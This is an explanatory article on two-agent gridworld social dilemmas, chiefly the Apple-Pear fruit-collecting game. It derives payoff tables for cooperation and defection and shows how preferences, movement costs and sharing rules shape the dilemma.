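# Two-agent gridworld games in which individual and collective reward conflict

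## What is a social dilemma, and why put one on a grid?

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, or fears being exploited if it doesn't, yet all do better if all cooperate. Economists, biologists and social scientists have long studied these dilemmas with small tables of payoffs. Computer scientists also build them into gridworlds, which are simulated grids where programs called agents move one cell at a time and learn by trial and error to collect rewards. In the Apple-Pear game, for example, two agents gather fruit, and each can take the fruit that the other prefers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) used this game in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* to test whether an agent can cooperate with a willing partner without being exploited by a selfish one.

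### The dilemma as a table

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

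The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a second story with the same structure that is closer to the games on a grid. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 3, and both together at 4, the payoffs are those in the table below, with Bill's listed first in each cell.

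| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 4 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him in both cases, and the same is true for Rose, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by giving. Neither can do better by switching alone, because a player who gives while the other keeps gets 0.

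Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and they label the four payoffs with letters. Each player gets R, the reward (here 3), when both cooperate, and P, the punishment (1), when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0), and the defector gets T, the temptation (4).

Not every set of four numbers makes a dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper in which researchers at DeepMind extended the idea from tables to gridworlds, require four conditions:

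- **R > P.** Mutual cooperation pays each player more than mutual defection. Otherwise two selfish players would lose nothing by their selfishness.
- **R > S.** A cooperator does better with a cooperating partner than with a defecting one. This excludes games in which defection does its victim no harm.
- **2R > T + S.** Two cooperators earn more between them than a cooperator and a defector do. This excludes games in which the players would do best by taking turns at exploiting each other. If T in the cap game were 7 instead of 4, players who alternated would average 3.5 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation.
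- **T > R or P > S, or both.** At least one motive to defect must exist. If neither did, a selfish player could cooperate without ever losing by it.

The two motives in the last condition are called greed and fear. Greed means T > R, so exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Fear means P > S, so being exploited yields a lower payoff than mutual defection. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S rather than for psychological states, and that is the sense that matters for a computer program. In the cap game, both differences equal 1.

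A game can be a dilemma with only one of the two. Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses face, has greed without fear. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give for it:

| Chicken | Cooperate (swerve) | Defect (go straight) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (swerve)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect (go straight)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

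A driver who expects the other to swerve does better going straight (4) than swerving (3). One who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because being exploited (1) is better than crashing (0). So each driver's best move is the opposite of what the other does.

Stag Hunt has fear without greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate (stag) | Defect (hare) |
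|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (stag)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect (hare)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner, since hunting the stag together yields 4 and deserting yields 3. But a hunter who waits for the stag while the partner goes after a hare gets 0. A self-interested hunter will therefore cooperate when sure that the partner will too, which is difficult to be sure of. With the payoffs above, a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from either choice. In the version printed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so the same hunter should choose the hare.

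The Prisoner's Dilemma combines both motives, with the payoffs in the order T > R > P > S. This makes it the hardest of the three, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still has a reason to defect. In a Stag Hunt, that certainty would be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

The third condition, 2R > T + S, determines whether mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest total reward. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* describes a form of Chicken in which this condition fails if the lone cooperator's payoff exceeds half of R. A cooperator and a defector then collect more in total than two cooperators, so scoring agents by their total reward would penalise them for both cooperating. Exchange games like the one with the caps avoid this problem because T + S always equals R + P, so the third condition holds whenever the first one does.

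### What the table leaves out

Real conflicts rarely come down to one choice between two labelled moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who own land beside a lake that garden fertiliser pollutes. Every month, an owner decides how much fertiliser to use, having seen what her neighbours did before and how the lake changed. Her cooperation is therefore a matter of degree and is spread over many decisions.

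Playing the table repeatedly captures only part of this, by letting players respond to each other's earlier moves. Wang and colleagues point out that each move in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is still easy to label as cooperative or not. In a real dilemma, the label applies to a long sequence of actions that may each mean little alone, and the payoff often arrives many steps later.

Leibo and colleagues add that the two players choose only roughly at the same time. A player who sees a rival set off towards a piece of fruit can turn back or speed up before the rival arrives. Each player also has an incomplete view, so it may have to guess what the other is doing.

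The table's most serious omission is skill. Choosing "cooperate" in a table takes no ability, but an agent in a simulated world has to learn how to cooperate while it is learning whether to. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a narrow corridor, where cooperating may mean standing aside to let a partner through and defecting may mean blocking the way. Either move can require good timing, and one can be much harder to learn than the other. Changing the values of R, P, S and T cannot capture that difference. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) rank this as the table's most important shortcoming, though they grant that repeated play and a finer range of actions can fix some of the others.

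A payoff table is easier to analyse than a simulated world, and Leibo and colleagues concede that the simpler model would be preferable if both led to the same conclusions. Their argument for the grid rests on a comparison between two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from play with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are near at the capture. Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone who had only the tables would expect similar behaviour in both. Yet when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, they defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that the difficult skill is aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack, so extra capacity helps defectors in Gathering and cooperators in Wolfpack. The comparison involved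 only one learning method and two network sizes, so it is weak evidence for any general law about capacity and cooperation, but it is enough to show that two conflicts with the same kind of table can turn out differently.

### Agents on a grid

A gridworld includes time, movement and skill but is small enough to study. An early example is the soccer game in Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two players play on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, each picks one of five actions (north, south, east, west or stand still), and the program carries out the two moves in random order. The player with the ball scores a point by stepping into the correct goal. A player who tries to enter the other's cell stays put, and the ball goes to the other player.

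Soccer on this board is a Markov game, a game that can have many states and in which the players' joint actions determine each player's reward and the next state. In soccer, a state consists of both players' positions and who has the ball. Chance can also affect the outcome, as the random order of moves does in soccer, and the joint actions then determine only the probabilities of what happens next. A two-by-two table is a Markov game with a single state.

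A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Part of a policy might be "If I have the ball and the way to the goal is clear, step towards the goal." Policies can involve chance. In Littman's game, a clever defender can forever block an attacker who always makes the same move in the same position, so a good attacker sometimes has to choose at random.

To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that an agent can expect over a whole game and give later rewards less weight. If r<sub>i</sub>(t) is agent i's reward at step t, its discounted long-term payoff from a starting state s is

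V<sub>i</sub>(s) = E[ r<sub>i</sub>(0) + γ r<sub>i</sub>(1) + γ² r<sub>i</sub>(2) + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Littman set γ to 0.9, so a goal scored at once counts as 1 and a goal scored ten steps later as about 0.35. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that play continues after each step. The payoff depends on both agents' policies, just as Bill's payoff depends on Rose's choice as well as his own.

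In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a policy by trial and error. At first it acts more or less at random. When a sequence of actions leads to reward, the learning algorithm makes those actions more likely in similar situations, and over many games the agent's play becomes purposeful. When two agents learn together, each one's improvement changes the environment the other is learning in, so a policy that worked well earlier in training may fail against the partner's new one.

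Littman's soccer game has every feature in this list except a dilemma. The two players' rewards always sum to zero, so no change in their policies can make both better off. Littman acknowledged that games of this kind can't be used to study cooperation.

### The design problem

In a payoff table, the designer chooses R, P, S and T directly. On a grid, the designer can set only which moves are legal, what penalty each move carries, and what reward each agent gets for reaching an object. The four payoffs then result from playing whole policies against each other.

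The task is therefore to find movement and reward rules under which a selfish learner, trained on its own reward, behaves differently from a learner trained on social welfare, the sum of both agents' rewards. Wang and colleagues produce their two basic policies with these two kinds of training, expecting the first to lead to defection and the second to cooperation. In the cap game, for example, a player who gives away a cap loses 1 whatever the other player does, so a selfish player always keeps it. A player who cares about the total always gives, because the other player gains 3 and the total rises by 2. Other measures of the common good are possible, and Du and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a very unequal split, but the sum is simple to compute and to train on.

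Many rules fail this test. If each agent has its own walled orchard, neither can affect the other's reward, and both kinds of learner pick their own fruit. If the two agents receive identical rewards, their interests don't conflict. Rules with the structure of a Stag Hunt give an uncertain result, because a selfish learner with a reliable partner will also cooperate. Even when the two kinds of learner clearly behave differently, the payoffs that their policies earn against each other must still satisfy the inequalities.

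One solution to Bill and Rose's dilemma is to trade. The dilemma exists because their tastes differ and each holds something worth more to the other. Du and colleagues note that such differences make gains from trade possible. In the Apple-Pear game, two agents on a grid also have different tastes, each preferring a different fruit but getting a reward for eating either.

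## What are the rules of the Apple-Pear game, and where does the conflict come from?

The Apple-Pear game has two agents, one blue and one red, and two pieces of fruit, an apple and a pear. The blue agent prefers the apple and the red agent prefers the pear. On each step, an agent moves one cell forward, backward, left or right, which reduces its reward by 0.01. It collects a fruit by entering the fruit's cell. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the fruit it prefers and 0.5 for the other. If both agents reach a fruit at the same time, each gets half the reward it would have got for that fruit alone. An episode, or one play of the game, lasts at most 100 steps.

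| | Blue agent gets | Red agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple, collected alone** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Pear, collected alone** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Apple, shared** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Pear, shared** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Each move** | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Wang, Hao and colleagues add in *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a shorter workshop version of their paper, that each agent observes a raw colour screenshot of the game. The screenshot doesn't include the other agent's choice of action or its rewards. For example, the blue agent can see that the pear has gone, but not that the red agent received a reward of 1 for it.

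### What the rules leave open

Neither version of the paper specifies the size of the grid, the starting positions of the agents and fruit, or whether fruit comes back after an agent collects it. The appendix in the longer version contains only further results. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether an episode ends once both fruits are gone, or what happens when an agent walks into the edge of the grid.

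Fruit very likely doesn't reappear after an agent collects it, judging by the rewards Wang and colleagues report. Across all the pairs of policies they tested, the two agents' combined reward averaged between 1.49 and 1.74. One apple and one pear can yield at most 2, and the total would probably have been higher than that if fruit reappeared. In the version of Gathering they tested, an apple reappears 40 frames after an agent collects it, and the combined reward was always above 150.

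The list of actions also leaves unclear whether an agent can stay where it is. Apple-Pear has only the four moves, so an agent apparently can't wait unless the program lets it push against the edge of the grid. Gathering has eight actions, including standing still.

### The two policies

Wang and colleagues say a fully defecting policy collects both fruits whenever the reward for collecting them exceeds the penalty for moving. A cooperative policy collects only the fruit its agent prefers, to maximise social welfare. In the workshop version, they describe defection as a matter of degree, where a more defecting policy tends to collect fruit regardless of its type.

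The penalty for moving rarely deters a defector. The less preferred fruit gives a reward of 0.5, which offsets the penalty for 50 moves, or half of the longest possible episode. With only a 50% chance of getting there first, the expected reward still offsets up to 25 moves. On a small grid, a defector will therefore go after the other agent's fruit whenever it has a reasonable chance of reaching it in time.

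An agent cooperates in this game by leaving its partner's fruit alone. It never fetches fruit or clears a path for its partner. Leaving fruit alone can still take some skill, because an agent collects any fruit whose cell it enters. A cooperative blue agent has to walk around a pear that lies between it and the apple.

In many positions the two policies lead to the same moves. If the blue agent starts next to the apple and the red agent next to the pear, each takes the fruit beside it whether it is a cooperator or a defector. Wang and colleagues saw this in their experiments when agents were close to their preferred fruit. The policies differ when an agent can get to the other's fruit first.

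### One episode, played four ways

The grid below shows a position of that kind. The layout is an illustration and doesn't come from Wang and colleagues.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Blue agent | Pear | |
| **2** | | | |
| **3** | | Apple | Red agent |

Each agent is one move from the fruit the other prefers and three moves from its own favourite. We assume that the agents move at the same time, that the episode ends when both fruits are gone, and that until then both agents move on every step and receive a penalty for each move.

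Suppose first that both agents cooperate. The blue agent has to avoid the pear in b1, so it goes down through a2 to a3, then right to b3, where it collects the apple. The red agent goes up through c2 to c1, then left to b1, where it collects the pear. Each agent gets 1 for its fruit and loses 0.03 for its three moves, which leaves 0.97 each and 1.94 in total.

Suppose the blue agent defects while the red agent cooperates. On the first step, the blue agent moves right to b1 and collects the pear for 0.5, while the red agent moves up to c2, heading for the same pear. That pear was the only fruit the red agent's policy allowed it to collect. On the second step, the blue agent moves down to b2 and the red agent moves up to c1. On the third, the blue agent moves down to b3 and collects the apple for 1, while the red agent moves again and collects nothing. The blue agent finishes with 1.47 and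 the red agent with −0.03.

The red agent in this episode started next to the apple and never took it. A cooperative policy, as Wang and colleagues describe it, does not include retaliation. Cooperating also still serves social welfare after the partner has defected, because the apple is worth 1 to the blue agent and only 0.5 to the red one.

If the red agent defects and the blue agent cooperates, the roles are reversed. The red agent moves left to b3 and collects the apple for 0.5, while the blue agent moves down to a2. The red agent then moves up through b2 to b1 and collects the pear for 1, while the blue agent spends those two steps moving without reward. The red agent gets 1.47 in total and the blue agent gets −0.03.

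If both agents defect, the episode lasts one step. The blue agent takes the pear, the red agent takes the apple, and each gets 0.5 minus the 0.01 penalty for one move, or 0.49. Each has taken the fruit the other prefers. Their total is 0.98, about half of what two cooperators get from the same position.

These are the results, with the blue agent's reward first:

| | Red cooperates | Red defects |
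|---|---|---|
| **Blue cooperates** | 0.97, 0.97 | −0.03, 1.47 |
| **Blue defects** | 1.47, −0.03 | 0.49, 0.49 |

The blue agent earns more by defecting, whatever the red agent does. Defection earns it 1.47 instead of 0.97 against a cooperator, and 0.49 instead of −0.03 against a defector. The red agent faces the same choice, so two selfish agents will both defect and get about half of what they would get by both cooperating.

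### A payoff table for the whole game

That starting position makes the conflict as strong as possible. If the apple and the pear are swapped, the conflict disappears because each agent starts next to its own favourite. All four pairings then end after one step, and each agent gets 0.99. A game with varied starting positions will include some positions with the conflict and some without it.

A simple model can represent the mixture. Like the grid above, it is an illustration and not Wang and colleagues' own. It leaves out movement costs and ties, and it assumes that a defector wins the other agent's preferred fruit with probability one half. A cooperator never competes for the other's fruit. The four payoffs are then:

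- **Both cooperate.** Each agent collects its own favourite, so R = 1.
- **A defector meets a cooperator.** The defector is sure of its own favourite and has an even chance of the other fruit, so T = 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25.
- **A cooperator meets a defector.** The cooperator has an even chance of keeping its favourite and gets nothing otherwise, so S = ½ × 1 = 0.5.
- **Both defect.** Each agent has an even chance of each fruit, so P = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

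| | Red cooperates | Red defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.25 |
| **Blue defects** | 1.25, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The numbers are the same if half of all episodes start from the position on the grid and half start with the fruits swapped. For example, without movement costs, a defector facing a cooperator gets 1.5 in the first position and 1 in the second, which averages to 1.25.

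The table satisfies all of the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues require of a social dilemma:

- **R > P**, since 1 is more than 0.75. Two agents that leave each other's fruit alone do better than two that compete for everything.
- **R > S**, since 1 is more than 0.5. A cooperator loses half of its expected reward if its partner defects.
- **2R > T + S**, since 2 is more than 1.75. Agents that took turns at exploiting each other would average only 0.875 an episode.
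- **T > R** (greed), since 1.25 is more than 1.
- **P > S** (fear), since 0.75 is more than 0.5.

With both greed and fear present, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

One table covers both agents because their preferences mirror each other. In a game that favours one agent, each agent has its own values of R, P, S and T, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the inequalities to hold for each agent separately.

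The probability of one half is a guess, but the kind of dilemma doesn't depend on it. If a defector wins the other's favourite with probability q, whichever policy the other agent follows, the payoffs are

R = 1, T = 1 + q/2, S = 1 − q, P = 1 − q/2.

T − R, P − S, R − P and 2R − (T + S) then all equal q/2, and R − S equals q, so every inequality holds when q > 0. The position on the grid is the case q = 1. At q = 0, neither agent can reach the other's fruit in time, so there is no dilemma. On a real grid, q may depend on the partner's policy, because a defecting partner can be away chasing the other fruit when the agent goes after the partner's favourite.

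Leaving out ties does little harm either. When the agents share an apple, the blue agent gets 0.5 and the red agent 0.25, the same as each would get on average from a coin toss for the whole apple.

The model is still only a rough guide to what trained agents earn. Its combined reward ranges from 1.5 for two defectors to 2 for two cooperators, while Wang and colleagues measured 1.49 to 1.74. The minimums nearly match, but the measured maximum is 0.26 lower. Movement costs would account for this gap if the two agents made a combined average of about 26 moves per episode, which is possible on a larger grid. Mistakes would have a similar effect, since the average total would fall by 0.25 if one fruit went to the wrong agent in every second episode. Individual rewards also varied less than in the model, from 0.67 to 0.97 instead of from 0.5 to 1.25. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues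 trained their defecting policies with some weight still on the partner's reward.

### Where the conflict comes from

On the small grid, defection lowers social welfare by changing which agent gets which fruit. The agents collect both fruits under all four pairings, but when the blue agent takes a pear that the red agent would otherwise have collected, the blue agent gains 0.5 and the red agent loses 1. Social welfare therefore falls by 0.5.

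This explains the totals in the simple model. Two cooperators never take the fruit they value less, and their total reward is 2. With one defector, an average of half a fruit per episode goes to the agent that values it less, and the total falls by 0.25, to 1.75. With two defectors, the average rises to one fruit and the total is 1.5. If both agents valued both fruits equally, taking a fruit would only move reward from one agent to the other, and the total would stay the same.

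A selfish agent has no reason to avoid this loss, because its own reward includes the 0.5 it gains but not the 1 its partner loses. In the simple model, an agent that cooperates by leaving the other's fruit alone gives up a 50% chance of gaining 0.5, which lowers its expected reward by 0.25. Its partner gets a 50% chance of gaining 1, which raises the partner's expected reward by 0.5.

Game theorists call a game with this structure a donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) defines it as a game in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. In the simple model, c is 0.25, b is 0.5, and each agent gets 0.75 when both defect. When both cooperate, each gets 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.

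Donation games have a property called equal gains from switching, which means that T − R equals P − S. An agent in the simple model gains 0.25 by switching from cooperation to defection, whatever its partner does. A selfish agent in a single episode therefore gains nothing by predicting its partner's policy, unlike a player of Chicken or Stag Hunt.

Bill and Rose's exchange of caps is also a donation game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so the cost is a third of the benefit. In Apple-Pear the cost is half of the benefit for every value of q, because the ratio comes from the two fruit rewards, 0.5 and 1. Nowak (2026) writes in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that many studies of repeated donation games found high levels of cooperation only when the cost was low compared with the benefit. By that measure, cooperation is harder to achieve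 in Apple-Pear than in the cap exchange, although Nowak's own simulations of large populations produced cooperation even when the cost was 95% of the benefit.

Like Bill and Rose, the agents would benefit from a trade after both have defected. The blue agent has then taken the pear and the red agent the apple, and a swap would raise each agent's fruit reward from 0.5 to 1. But the game has no action for carrying fruit, handing it over or paying for it. An agent gets its reward when it enters the fruit's cell, so a fruit can go to the agent that values it more only if the other agent leaves it alone.

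## What happens when the preferences, movement cost or sharing rule change?

In the simple model of the Apple-Pear game, the less-liked fruit was worth half as much as the favourite, and the movement cost was left out. Other values can strengthen, weaken or remove the dilemma. The formulas below extend that model and, like it, don't come from Wang and colleagues.

Let an agent's favourite fruit be worth 1 and the other fruit v. As before, q is the probability that a defector wins its partner's favourite. Going after that fruit adds d steps to the defector's route, and each step costs c. The four payoffs are then:

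- **Both cooperate:** R = 1
- **A defector meets a cooperator:** T = 1 + qv − cd
- **A cooperator meets a defector:** S = 1 − q
- **Both defect:** P = 1 − q + qv − cd

Subtracting them from each other gives

T − R = P − S = qv − cd,

R − P = 2R − (T + S) = q(1 − v) + cd,

R − S = q.

The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when two conditions hold. First, qv > cd, so the other agent's fruit is worth the detour on average and each agent is tempted to defect. Second, q(1 − v) + cd > 0, so defection is wasteful, either because a fruit goes to the agent that values it less or because the agents spend steps on a chase.

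The formulas leave out the cost of reaching one's own favourite because it lowers all four payoffs by about the same amount. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a payoff table remains a social dilemma if the same number is added to every reward or every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. A game with fruits worth 10 and 5 and a step cost of 0.1 would therefore be the same dilemma as Apple-Pear.

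Greed and fear are equal in this model, so they appear and disappear together. Nowak arranges the symmetric two-by-two games on a plane divided into quarters for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (under the name Snowdrift), Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Games with equal greed and fear lie on a line that runs from the Prisoner's Dilemma into Harmony without passing through Chicken or Stag Hunt. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* includes a related proof that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only symmetric two-by-two game that can represent a donation game in which giving leaves the giver worse off.

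This result assumes that q and d don't depend on the partner's policy, and that a defector incurs the full movement cost of the detour even if the fruit disappears before the defector arrives. It also ignores which fruit a defector goes for first, although that choice can change the type of game.

Suppose the agents start in opposite corners of a two-by-two board, with the fruits in the other two corners. Each agent is one step from each fruit, movement is free, and a defector goes for its partner's favourite first. If only one agent defects, both reach the cooperator's favourite together and share it. The cooperator gets 0.5, while the defector gets v/2 and then collects its own favourite, worth 1. If both defect, each takes the fruit the other prefers and gets v. At v = 0.5, P and S are both 0.5, so there is greed but no fear. At v = 0.4, the payoffs are R = 1, T = 1.2, S = 0.5 and P =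 0.4, which is a game of Chicken.

### Preferences

The next table returns to the general formulas, with free movement and q = 0.5.

| Value of the less-liked fruit (v) | R | T | S | P | Total for two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

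As v rises, defection becomes more tempting and less wasteful. At v = 0, an agent gains nothing by taking its partner's favourite, so even a tiny movement cost gives it a reason to stay away. At v = 1, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in Littman's soccer game. There is then no dilemma, because two defectors do as well as two cooperators.

Between these extremes, a cooperator gives up v for every 1 that its partner gains. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, propose a measure of how strong such a dilemma is. They let agents agree in advance to give away a fixed share of their rewards. The self-interest level is the largest share that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In large games, they estimate it by training agents that keep smaller and smaller shares until the total reward is about as high as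 when agents share everything equally.

In Apple-Pear with free movement, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of its partner's. If the blue agent takes a pear that the red agent would have collected, it gains sv from its own reward and loses 1 − s from the red agent's. It prefers to leave the pear when sv < 1 − s, or s < 1/(1 + v). This limit on s is two thirds at v = 0.5 and 80% at v = 0.25. It falls towards 50% as v approaches 1, and at 50% both agents are in effect maximising the total reward.

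So far, the two agents have had mirror-image preferences. *Fairness over Equality* describes an unequal dilemma in which one of two prisoners serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever either prisoner does. That prisoner's best outcome is worse than the other's worst, but both still face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Unequal rewards can, however, change which policy is best for social welfare. Suppose the blue agent's rewards triple, to 3 for an apple and 1.5 for a pear, while the red agent still gets 1 for a pear and 0.5 for an apple. The inequalities still hold for each agent separately, but the blue agent now gets more from a pear than the red agent does. If the blue agent takes both fruits, the total is 4.5, compared with 4 if each agent takes its favourite. Training on the sum of rewards would therefore teach the blue agent to take both fruits, which was defection in the original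 game. *Fairness over Equality* proposes measuring each agent's reward against its own lowest and highest rewards, and on that scale the tripling makes no difference.

### Movement cost and distance

With q and v both at 0.5, raising the step cost from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the longest detour worth making from 25 steps to two and a half. These are the payoffs for a four-step detour:

| Step cost (c) | R | T | S | P |
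|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the detour has a movement cost of 0.04, and defecting earns an agent 0.21 more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. In the last row, the detour's movement cost is 0.4, and defecting earns 0.15 less than cooperating. A selfish agent would then stay away from the other's fruit, so the dilemma disappears. Even the fully defecting policy described by Wang and colleagues would behave like the cooperative one here.

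The middle row is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a mild one. A cooperator gives up only 0.05, and its partner gains 0.5.

Movement cost can also create a dilemma where preferences alone would not. If the agents like both fruits equally (v = 1), a four-step detour at 0.01 per step gives R = 1, T = 1.46, S = 0.5 and P = 0.96. Two defectors collect as much fruit as two cooperators, but each loses 0.04 to the detour. The loss is small, yet cooperation is hard to sustain because an agent must give up 0.46 for its partner to gain 0.5, a ratio of 92%. Near that ratio, cooperation in Nowak's simulated populations could collapse and later recover.

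A detour can reduce the defector's return even without a movement cost, because the defector waits longer for its own favourite. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 by default. With that factor, an apple worth 1 is worth about 0.96 if the agent collects it four steps later, so the delay reduces the return by almost as much as a movement cost of 0.01 on each of four steps.

Where the agents start affects both q and d. If both agents head straight for the pear, the closer one wins it, and if they are equally close they share it. In any one position, q is therefore 0, ½ or 1, and other values are averages over many positions. For a blue agent that takes the pear on its way to the apple, the detour is

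d = (steps to the pear) + (steps from the pear to the apple) − (steps straight to the apple).

In the three-by-three example from earlier, the blue agent needs 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 extra steps to take the pear, because it lies on one of the shortest routes to the apple. Raising the step cost to 0.1 leaves that position a Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 0.7, T = 1.2, S = −0.3 and P = 0.4. A higher movement cost therefore reduces the number of positions with a dilemma but may not remove them all. Under the definitions of both Leibo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, one such starting state is enough for the whole game to qualify as a dilemma.

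If the step cost in that position rises to 0.25, the dilemma disappears for a different reason. Cooperation takes three moves and mutual defection takes one, so each agent gets 0.25 either way. Above that cost, both agents do better by taking the nearest fruit and ending the episode.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) includes a two-player grid game in which the temptation does not depend on position. The agents start at opposite ends of a row of cells. For every cell an agent moves towards the other's end, its own reward per step rises by 1 and the other's falls by 2. Every state therefore presents a dilemma, with the same ratio of cost to benefit as in Apple-Pear with free movement.

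Distance has a less regular effect when both agents want the same thing. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies two foragers on a line of cells. Both start at a small reward at one end and don't know about a larger one at the other. They can keep collecting from either reward, but they get nothing while travelling and split the reward when they are in the same cell. Each forager's strategy is its exploration rate, the probability that it makes a random move instead of heading for (or staying at) the best reward it has found.

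When the larger reward is far away or not much larger, both foragers stay at the small one, even though in many cases the pair would collect more if one explored. At intermediate distances, one stays and the other explores, which works well for the pair. When the larger reward is closer or more valuable, both explore, leaving the small reward uncollected much of the time and splitting the large one when they meet there. With a reward 2.1 times as large and four cells away, two explorers can settle into a pattern that yields only 84% of what one explorer and one stayer would collect. If the distant reward is valuable enough, though, the pair does best when both explore.

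Wolfe and Plotkin distinguish collective dilemmas, in which another outcome has a higher total, from Pareto dilemmas, in which that outcome is also better for each agent. When each forager chooses its best exploration rate, most of the dilemmas that remain are only collective, because the pair can gain only if one forager accepts less. Apple-Pear is a Pareto dilemma whenever it meets the inequalities, since R > P for both agents.

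### The sharing rule

In Apple-Pear, two agents that share a fruit get 0.75 in total, compared with 1 if the agent that prefers it takes it alone. Monster-Hunt, a grid game in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022), settles ties over apples at random instead of splitting the reward. Using that rule in Apple-Pear would make individual episodes less predictable but leave the four expected payoffs unchanged, because a coin toss gives the same averages as splitting.

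Suppose a more generous sharing rule gives each agent a fraction f of what a shared fruit is worth to it. The total from a shared fruit is then f(1 + v), which exceeds 1 when f > 1/(1 + v). In Apple-Pear, where v = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

To see how this affects the dilemma, assume that movement is free and that a defector always reaches its partner's favourite at the same moment as its partner. The payoffs are R = 1, T = 1 + fv, S = f and P = f(1 + v). With v = 0.5, they take these values:

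| Fraction for each agent (f) | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The first row is the same as in the simple model. In all three rows, a selfish agent does better by going to both fruits. At f = 4/5, the pair also does better this way, because two agents that visit both fruits together get 1.2 each instead of 1. There is then no dilemma, because the policy that counted as defection now maximises social welfare.

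Movement costs raise the threshold slightly, to (1 + cd)/(1 + v). For a four-step detour at 0.01 per step, it rises from 0.667 to 0.693.

Some existing games use a sharing fraction above the threshold. In the predator-prey game in *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021), an agent that catches prey alone gets 1, while agents next to each other at the capture get 0.6 each. Both value the prey equally, so the threshold is one half and sharing gives a higher total, 1.2. The same fraction in Apple-Pear would give a total of only 0.9, so the agents should still keep apart. The *JaxMARL* (2023) version of the Coin Game duplicates a coin that both agents reach together, which makes f = 1.

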